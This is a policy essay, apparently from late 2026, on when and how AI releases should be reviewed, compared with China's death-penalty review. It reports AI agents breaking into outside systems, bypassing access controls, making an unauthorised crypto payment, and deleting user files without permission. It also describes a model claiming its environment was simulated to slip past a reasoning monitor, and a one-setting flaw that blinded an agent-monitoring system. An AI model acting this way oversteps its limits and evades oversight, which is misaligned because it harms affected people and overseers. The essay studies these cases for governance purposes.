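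OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in his *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September that no personal information was believed to be involved, although investigations were continuing. He also thought OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The breach seems to have done little lasting harm, mainly because the portal held little sensitive data. If the agent had copied patient records, a warning 83 days later would have been almost useless to the patients.

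Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had listed 19 such cases by mid-October. Most were from May or June and were discovered or disclosed months later. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

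A review only at release would have come too late to prevent any of the harm in Anthropic's tests. It would never have happened for the research model that led the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not intend to release that model. To prevent this kind of harm, someone has to check the test environment before the model gets its tools, and confirm that the machines are really offline and that somebody can see and stop what the model is doing. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Checking for isolation should be much quicker than judging whether a model is safe, and it does not depend on test results that do not exist yet.

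Outside reviewers need the same precautions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions in that test too. A law that required more outside testing without setting rules for it could therefore cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

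### Use inside the company

A developer can stop using a model internally whenever it wants. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator thezvi praises OpenAI for doing so while it built new safeguards.

The work the model has already done is harder to undo. If it wrote some of the company's software, engineers can go back over the code, though they may not know what they are looking for. If it produced training data for a successor, and that successor helped to train another model, the company might have to discard both. Discarding them becomes more expensive with each generation, so over months the company gradually loses the chance to reverse internal use, and nobody outside the company can see this happening.

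The size of the risk is disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR's objection does not show that the risk is high, but it concerns internal use, which a review at release would miss. The best times to review internal use are before it becomes widespread and again before the model's work goes into a successor.

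### Hosted release

After a hosted release, the developer can still withdraw the model or cut off particular users, which is an advantage over an open-weight release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. But banning a user does not take back what the model has already given them. If it has helped someone steal a database or understand how to make a weapon, they keep the data or the knowledge. Competitors can also collect a hosted model's answers and train their own model to imitate it (distillation), and withdrawing the original does not affect the imitation.

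A developer can switch a model off quickly, so most of the delay comes from discovering a reason to do so. OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were running on OpenAI's own systems and writing down much of their reasoning. People who misuse a released model have more reason to hide it, and the developer cannot see some of what they do with the model's answers.

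### Open-weight release

An open-weight release becomes irreversible once someone who will not delete the weights has downloaded them. For a popular model, this probably takes minutes. Although the PyPI package was available for about an hour and nobody had advertised it, 15 systems ran it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can release a corrected version later, but it cannot make anyone install it. It also loses the safeguards that work outside the weights, such as filters, because anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave them out. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Similarly, a developer can retract a paper about a dangerous technique but cannot make its readers forget the method.

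Irreversible steps are not always harmful, and many open-weight models are probably well worth releasing. Refusing a release may also only delay the danger by some months, since OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those in the July incident. That delay could still be valuable if people use it to fix the weaknesses that such models exploit.

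A review is useful only before the developer uploads the model's weights, ideally after a period of hosted use has shown what people do with the model.

### An agent's own actions

An agent acting for a user can do something irreversible within seconds. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, describes several developers' reports that the model deleted their files and databases without permission. Undoing such a deletion depends on the user having a recent backup, which the model's developer cannot provide after the event.

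Other mistakes are irreversible but easy to compensate for. On 26 June a model that OpenAI was testing found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet details online and made a payment from the wallet. Forlini reports that the model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI did not discover the payment until September but could still repay the owner in full, whereas it could not fully compensate somebody whose medical history had leaked.

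An outside body could approve the rules an agent works under, even though it cannot approve each action when the agent takes thousands. The rules might let the agent read files freely but require a person's consent before it spends money or contacts an outside system. Some rules can make an irreversible action reversible. For example, if the agent can delete files only by moving them to a folder that empties after 30 days, a person has that long to restore a file deleted by mistake.

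Automatic monitors can also block an action before it happens. In Anthropic's tests, its newest blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, although Anthropic had built them after learning of the first incidents. Another new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true. The judges in Beijing face a similar problem when they rely on a file the police compiled.

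### How a release differs from an execution

In a Chinese capital case, everybody knows that the execution is the irreversible act and that the Supreme People's Court has to authorise it. But nobody at Anthropic decided to attack a real company, so a mandatory review would do little to prevent accidents of this kind unless it also covered the conditions under which models run.

A court and a developer can both keep their options open by waiting, but the developer can also release a model gradually and learn from what happens. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

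This kind of evidence is useful but limited. A model with a 1% chance of causing a major incident each day would have a 74% chance of causing none in its first 30 days. METR also could not have drawn on these weeks of use before the release.

An AI release can also harm far more people than a wrongful execution, which kills one person whom the court knows by name and who can at least try to argue against it. The people harmed by a release may never learn that it was under review. Suppose one release in 10,000 leads to 100,000 deaths and the rest cause none. The average is then ten deaths per release. Nobody knows the real figures, but harm on this scale is why review might be worthwhile even if mistaken releases are much rarer than errors in capital cases.

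Finally, undoing a release can do harm. If a hospital has built its record-keeping around a hosted model, withdrawing the model could put patients at risk, so the developer will hesitate to do it on weak evidence. A release becomes harder to reverse as more people rely on the model, even though the developer can still switch it off. Halting an execution can also hurt people, especially the victim's family, but it doesn't take away something that thousands of people use every day.

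The table below lists the steps roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. Where testing belongs depends on how isolated it is, because a test on machines connected to the internet is no easier to undo than whatever the model does there.

| Step | What the developer can undo | Possible scale of harm | Latest useful moment for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without tools | Almost everything, by deleting the weights, unless someone has copied them | Small in itself, very large if someone steals a dangerous model | Before the run, while there are no weights to steal and little money spent |
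| Training or testing with tools | The run itself, but not actions that reach outside systems | Modest in the known cases, larger with more capable models | Before the model gets its tools |
| Internal use | Access at once, past work only with difficulty | Very large if the model corrupts its successors | Before wide use, and again before its work goes into a successor |
| Hosted release | Access quickly, but not completed misuse or imitations | Very large, since many people can use the model at once | Before launch, and again before each major expansion |
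| An agent's own actions | Depends on the action and on backups | From one lost file to an attack on essential services | Before the agent gets permission for that kind of action |
| Open-weight release | Almost nothing after the first downloads | Very large, and the developer cannot limit it later | Before the upload, preferably after a period of hosted use |

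## What would start a review and whether a developer could avoid it

The death penalty review is hard to avoid because a single unmistakable event starts it, nobody has to request it, and nobody can waive it. The sentence also has no legal effect without the review, so the prisoner is not executed if the judges never get to the file.

The AI laws of December 2026 mostly apply automatically too, and a developer cannot opt out. But nearly all of them require the developer to publish or report something, and let it release the model without waiting for an answer. It can also be hard to tell which models the laws cover.

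### Duties to publish and report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies get the power to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later rules.

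New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with SB 53 as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the audit requirement a first among the states.

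These duties are useful, but they do much less than a review that must approve a deployment before it can go ahead. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery doesn't start until the developer notices the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own incidents. A yearly audit may come many months after a release, and if the weights are public by then, the auditor can only explain what went wrong.

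Legislators have tried to go further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and New York dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models from the final RAISE Act. Even SB 1047 and the earlier version of the RAISE Act would have let the developer judge the risk first.

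The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release one.

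### China's filing rule

The closest match to the death penalty review is also Chinese. Interim measures from 2023 require a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. This is officially a filing rather than a licence, but in practice regulators test the service and can ask for changes, and the company normally waits for them to accept the filing before it launches.

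But for the assessment, companies test their models against a national standard that concentrates on forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights rather than on catastrophic risks. A model could do well on these tests and still be able to help somebody make a biological weapon. The measures also exclude internal use, and because they regulate services, it is unclear how far they apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

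Chinese companies have put hundreds of services through the process and kept producing competitive models, which is still some evidence that requiring approval before launch need not stop an industry. But it is weak evidence about how burdensome a review of irreversible deployments would be, because checking a model's answers to a list of questions is much easier than finding out what the model could help an expert do.

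| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Main duties | Must it wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and model reports, report incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No |
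| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | No, but the Commission can restrict a model later |
| China's measures for generative AI | A public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | In practice, yes |
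| White House framework | The developer's agreement | Early access for government testers | Not formally |

### The White House framework

Formally, any developer can decline the federal review that the June order set up. By the end of July, it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was really voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

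On 12 June, American export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, and access resumed on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that government approval has become the practice, whatever the official documents call it.

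If so, the White House has acquired something like the power of the Supreme People's Court without a statute granting it. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls this "ad hoc governance" and argues for a mandatory process, like those for cars, medicines and nuclear technology. The informal version can stop a release, and it did so faster than any legislature could have acted. But a developer cannot know beforehand which models officials will review or what they will require. Because no rule requires the review, the government can also let a favoured company skip it.

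The voluntary accord between the White House and six large companies has similar weaknesses. Stan reports that the companies set themselves deadlines to hire auditors by the end of December and to complete control standards and board reviews in January. Public deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but a company that misses a deadline can still release its model.

### Promises a developer can withdraw

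In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. This was a kind of review that the company conducted itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The new policy still provides for delay, but only if the company believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

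Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could put the strongest safeguards in place alone.

The argument about competition has some force. If the leading developer is two months ahead of the next one and pauses for six, it delays the arrival of more capable models by at most two months and loses its lead, along with any influence that came with it. But the pause would still prevent harm from that developer's own models, including harm during training and internal use. A commitment that lapses under competition also offers little protection when it matters, because competitors were always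 likely to be close behind when the promise became hard to keep.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME magazine he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. He argued that a fixed threshold can act as a tripwire, and that without one the danger can grow slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In November the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" also cited the dropped commitment, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

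SB 53 would not have prevented the change. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. A provincial court in China cannot exempt itself from review by giving its reasons. If anything, Anthropic's reasons are a good argument for mandatory review, because a rule that binds every competitor removes much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping.

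### Approval and the power to block

Several bills are before Congress, and nearly all would let somebody stop a dangerous model, but they differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under an approval rule, the developer has to wait until the reviewer agrees, while a power to block lets the developer go ahead unless the reviewer intervenes in time.

Whether a reviewer merely has the power to block models or must approve each one before deployment can matter more than the quality of its tests. Suppose a reviewer examines 10 dangerous models and 990 harmless ones. It recognises the danger in 3 of the 10, wrongly clears 2 and is unsure about 5. It also wrongly judges 50 of the harmless models dangerous, clears 594 and is unsure about 346. With a power to block, it stops 3 dangerous models and 50 harmless ones. Under an approval rule, it also holds back the models it is unsure about, so the same tests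 stop 8 dangerous models and 396 harmless ones. The approval rule therefore delays about 70 more harmless models for each additional dangerous one it stops, though further testing would presumably clear many of the harmless ones.

That drawback may well be acceptable for an open-weight release, where a mistake is permanent. The case for accepting it is weaker for a hosted release, because a reviewer that becomes sure of the danger a month later can still have the model withdrawn.

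Of the three main bills, only Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would make every advanced model wait for approval. The SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators and a power to block models. Hashim and colleagues note that it would also let regulators limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Those powers would apply before release, when the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic happened. Representative Celeste Maloy, the act's Republican sponsor, says developers should show "they've done their homework" before models go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

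The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, summarises the July 2026 version, which has since been revised. That version would require developers to publish a report before or when they release a new model and to tell the government about critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would also have to be assessed by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. An earlier draft, which the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends, would have let a state or federal attorney general go to court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous.

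Other proposals also leave release as the default. Three senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, but they had published no text when Stan (2026) described the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Developers would have to build the technical means to obey. This is a sensible precaution, but it would work only for hosted models.

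OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require something between a report and an approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, would have to evaluate a model before release, but it could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI can examine three models within the deadline and five developers submit one each in the same month, two models can be released unexamined. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. If CAISI spent all of it on testing the five or so leading developers' models, it would have $3 million per developer, a hundredth of what a leading model can cost to build.

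A deadline protects developers from an agency that delays a decision to avoid blame. China's review has no deadline, and recent reviews have often taken over a year. One could keep the deadline but reverse its effect for open-weight releases, so that when time runs out, the weights stay private and a judge decides whether to give the agency more time.

### Anthropic's threshold of harm

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which the government could suspend a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An independent evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend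 the model, and no other agency or official could do so.

So three parties have to act before a model is suspended. If a model is dangerous and each party independently does its part 70% of the time, the chance of a suspension is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Requiring all three to act makes refusals rare, just as Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy makes approvals rare by requiring everyone to agree to them.

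The word "imminent" may be a larger obstacle than the numbers. An open-weight model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually helping someone kill a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, far above the threshold of 50, yet a judge could reasonably find no imminent threat. By the time a particular group was preparing an attack, the weights would have been public for months. The standard suits a hosted model whose users are already doing something alarming, because a suspension would take effect at once.

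Still, there is a reasonable argument for putting a judge in charge. The government had just halted two of Anthropic's models through export controls, and a court that must hear evidence is harder to use against a company that has annoyed the White House. Anthropic calls the policies "sensible", but legislators have grounds to read the draft sceptically, because the policies would regulate Anthropic itself and the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

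### Deciding which models count

AI laws usually set their threshold by the amount of computing used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those only after training or even release, whereas they plan a large run's computing in advance.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is too big to start by accident. It would take 30,000 chips a little over three months if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Only a few companies can afford that, which keeps the burden off everybody else. But the choice of threshold matters, because GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above today's European threshold and below the Californian one.

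The link between computing and danger also weakens with time. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to produce today, and better methods halve that every year. In two years it takes 10²⁶, and after that a developer can produce it without crossing the line. A developer can stay below the line even sooner by training a small model on a large one's answers. The paper's argument depends on progress continuing to come mainly from more computing, and the paper says that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

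A developer might also avoid review by not declaring a training run. The paper describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared training, and inspectors can detect the missed reply without seeing what the chip is computing. These checks could make a large secret run risky for the company, but inspectors would first have to know where the chips are.

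Revenue thresholds are easier to check but worse at identifying danger. They spare small firms the paperwork, but a well-funded start-up can train a very capable model before it has sold anything. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the July FRONTIER Act, lists three tiers. Any developer above 10²⁶ operations must file reports. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit. The top tier, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, adds continuing outside assessment and would cover roughly five companies. If a developer has to meet both conditions, one that spent $20 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Counting whichever figure is higher would close that gap.

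Definitions of harm also leave gaps, because state laws count deaths or damage as a catastrophe only if they come from a single incident. If a model helped a hundred criminals cause $20 million of damage each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the $1 billion threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 left out the single-incident condition.

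Some prefer to define the frontier by what models can do. The World Internet Conference sets no fixed computing threshold, and says that the boundary also shifts with a model's tools, permissions and surroundings. This definition is closer to the risk, since a model that can run code on the open internet is more dangerous than the same model without that ability. But it is circular as a legal trigger, because somebody has to test the model to learn whether it needs testing. If the developer does that first test, the developer decides whether its own model is reviewed.

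Developers could also use updates to avoid review. The July FRONTIER Act covered a "new or substantially modified" model, and a developer could call almost any change minor. Ten updates that each improve a model by 3% make it 34% better in total, though no single update looks substantial. The law should therefore define a substantial modification relative to the last version the reviewer examined, not the last one released.

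A law can make the trigger for review clearer by tying it to specific events, though no threshold will be as clear as a death sentence. The regulator could keep a list of developers, chosen by computing, spending or test results, and require each to apply before it published weights, opened a new model to customers or gave one to its own staff for general use. Those events are fairly easy to recognise, at least for people inside the company. A developer just below the cut-off would still escape review, as a Chinese court can by passing a suspended death sentence, so the regulator would also need the power to add a developer to the list.

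None of this binds a foreign developer that publishes its weights abroad, because anyone in California can download them. A national review can cover every hosted service offered in the country, but for open weights it can control only companies within reach of the country's courts.

### Limits in American law

A rule that requires government approval before publication looks like censorship, and American courts call it a prior restraint. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect an approval rule for AI models to survive a legal challenge if Congress writes it carefully. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, so this view comes from people sympathetic to such rules.

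They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Their main example is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, about a researcher who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. The courts treated source code as speech because people read and discuss it, but did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights resemble object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers the way they read source code. The case set no binding precedent, though, so a developer that refused to apply for approval would have a real chance of at least delaying the law.

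If judges did treat weights as speech, the design of the review would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a prior restraint only if it was brief, led quickly to a court decision, and required the censor to go to court and justify the ban. Later cases relaxed the last condition for some kinds of licence. An open-ended review like the one in Beijing would fail the *Freedman* test, but a fixed waiting period might pass if the agency then had to persuade a judge.

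Secrecy about research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher consider a scheme for classifying dangerous AI findings, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear ones, and conclude that courts would presume it unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A review of models can mostly avoid this problem by not restricting what researchers publish, but this would let dangerous methods spread.

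They think the greater difficulty is administrative. Courts expect Congress to authorise major decisions clearly, so an agency cannot base a licensing regime on old statutes. That makes the White House's use of export controls look vulnerable to legal challenge, although the companies have had good reasons not to sue an administration they depend on. New rules also take a long time to write. If an agency needs 18 months to change a threshold and models improve every few months, each threshold will be out of date when it takes effect. Congress could write the first threshold into the law and let the agency adjust it quickly within set limits.

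Due process concerns them least, but they advise legislators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The Chinese rule is a useful example because a death sentence has no effect before approval, so the lower court loses nothing if approval is refused. If a law likewise said that nobody had a right to release a covered model before approval, a refusal would take nothing away from the developer. Withdrawing an approval later would need a fuller hearing.

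### Exceptions for emergencies

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the Act became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the Act's biggest problem. A model at the frontier when the law passed would probably have fallen behind by the time ordinary review began, so the government would have to rely mostly on emergency orders for the first generation or two of models.

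An exemption that lets a developer skip the review is much more dangerous. If a rival country announced a better model, officials might decide that a domestic company could not wait two months for approval. The EU AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. China's 1983 delegation, which let provincial courts approve executions "when necessary", shows how long such an exception can last.

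A law could limit the damage from exemptions by restricting each one to a single named model and a few weeks, with a full review to follow. The official who granted it would have to sign it and give the legislature reasons. It should cover only reversible steps, such as hosted use by a government agency. That would exclude publishing weights, because a later review could not undo the release.

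## Who would review a model and what they could see

Even a mandatory review will achieve little if the reviewer depends on the developer for income or evidence. The Supreme People's Court earns nothing from the sentences it approves, but it relies heavily on evidence from the people whose work it checks. Most possible reviewers of AI models would also rely on the developer for evidence, and some would rely on it for money.

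### Four kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent in four ways. It is independent of the first decision-maker if that party has no authority over it, and financially independent if it earns the same whatever it decides. Its evidence is independent if it can get information that the party under review did not select. It is politically independent if no official can tell it how to decide.

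The Supreme People's Court is largely independent of the courts it reviews and has no financial reason to approve a sentence. The provincial high courts that approved executions before 2007 were less independent and had some financial reason to approve them.

The Supreme People's Court has much less independent evidence, because its judges start from the file that the police and lower courts compiled, although the judges can demand more evidence. The court also has little political independence, because the Communist Party leads it.

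Changing who pays a reviewer does little if the reviewer cannot see the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the available evidence reveals the danger in 30% of dangerous models, and that a reviewer who depends on the developer for income reports it in 70% of those cases, or 21% of all dangerous models. Paying the reviewer from a public fund might lead it to report every danger it finds, which would raise the figure to 30%. If better evidence revealed the danger in 60% of dangerous models, the figure would rise to 42%, even with the developer still paying the reviewer.

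### The possible reviewers

A developer's own safety board could see everything in the company and act within hours, but its members answer to the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety policies of twelve developers. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. The policies were often unclear about who could veto a decision. The scores cover only written commitments, so developers may do better in practice, but outsiders cannot rely on an unwritten veto.

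Paid auditors come from outside, but the developer usually chooses them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. An auditor with five equally large clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. Illinois will require auditors to be financially independent of the developer, but the developer will still hire them.

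Licensed verification organisations could solve this problem if someone other than the developer assigned their work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay a compulsory fee into a fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the reviewer. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. This is probably the best available way to pay reviewers, but no such fund exists yet. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official recognition as verifiers but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five verifiers.

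Kalkar and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. That is a good idea, but what happens after such a report matters more. A developer that can release the model anyway may gain by withholding evidence, but if release requires approval, withholding evidence only delays the release.

Government institutes such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain do not depend on developers for income. They can test models before release and advise ministers or officials, but they mostly rely on developers to share models voluntarily, and neither can block a release. Both sit inside government departments. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary renamed the American institute CAISI and gave it tasks that include protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. That task could put CAISI under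 pressure to be lenient with American companies.

A regulator with legal powers would be the closest equivalent to the Supreme People's Court. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a model, demand documents, appoint outside experts to evaluate the model, and request access to it, including its source code. No US statute gives an agency comparable powers over frontier models.

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. They describe current arrangements, except that the verification organisation is one paid by a compulsory fund.

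| Reviewer | Independent of the first decision-maker | Of its money | Of its evidence | Of politics | Power today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme People's Court | High | High | Low to medium | Low | Can stop any execution |
| Developer's safety board | Low | Low | Low | High | Can stop a release if the company lets it |
| Paid auditor | Medium | Low | Low | Fairly high | Can report what its contract allows |
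| Verification organisation paid by a fund | High | High | Depends on its legal powers | Depends on who licenses it | None, since no fund exists |
| CAISI or the AI Security Institute | High | High | Low to medium | Low | Can test and advise |
| European Commission | High | High | Fairly high on paper | Medium | Can demand access and restrict a model |

### What different kinds of access reveal

A reviewer who can see only a model's outputs can ask it questions and judge its answers, which may reveal that the model will help someone build a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. But a company runs many versions of its models, and good behaviour by the public version is weak evidence about an internal one with fewer safeguards.

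Internal documents let a reviewer check whether the company ran the tests it describes and who approved the result. But the company wrote them, so they have the same weakness as the police file in a Chinese capital case. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that a reviewer who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

A reviewer with access to the weights can study what happens inside the model as it produces an answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

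Training records can show whether the developer accidentally rewarded bad behaviour. For example, a model might have learned to deceive its graders because deception earned higher scores. The records also show when a problem began, which matters if the developer has used earlier versions internally.

Interviews with employees can reveal problems the reviewer did not know to look for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

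Some flaws are visible only in the company's live systems. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel the agents' activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and questioning the finished model would not have revealed it.

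*Frontier AI Auditing* combines these kinds of access into four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks or months and relies mainly on querying the model, with some internal information. The second takes at least several months and adds partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs and interviews across the company. The third takes years and gives full access. Only the fourth aims to rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so any approval for now would rest partly on trust that the company is not lying.

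### What OpenAI's reviewers get

After the Hugging Face break-in, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will work inside the company. This arrangement is a clear improvement on the six-day investigation, but its terms fall well short of what Altman promised.

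Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one outside review. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI for the work but depends on it for nearly all the evidence. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. But OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

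Six people from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine training, tests and internal use. If an employee contacts them without prior approval, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could deter the employees with the most serious concerns. The judge in Beijing who sent lower-court staff out of the room was trying to avoid a similar problem.

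Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can reveal when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This protection is important because readers will at least know that there is a gap.

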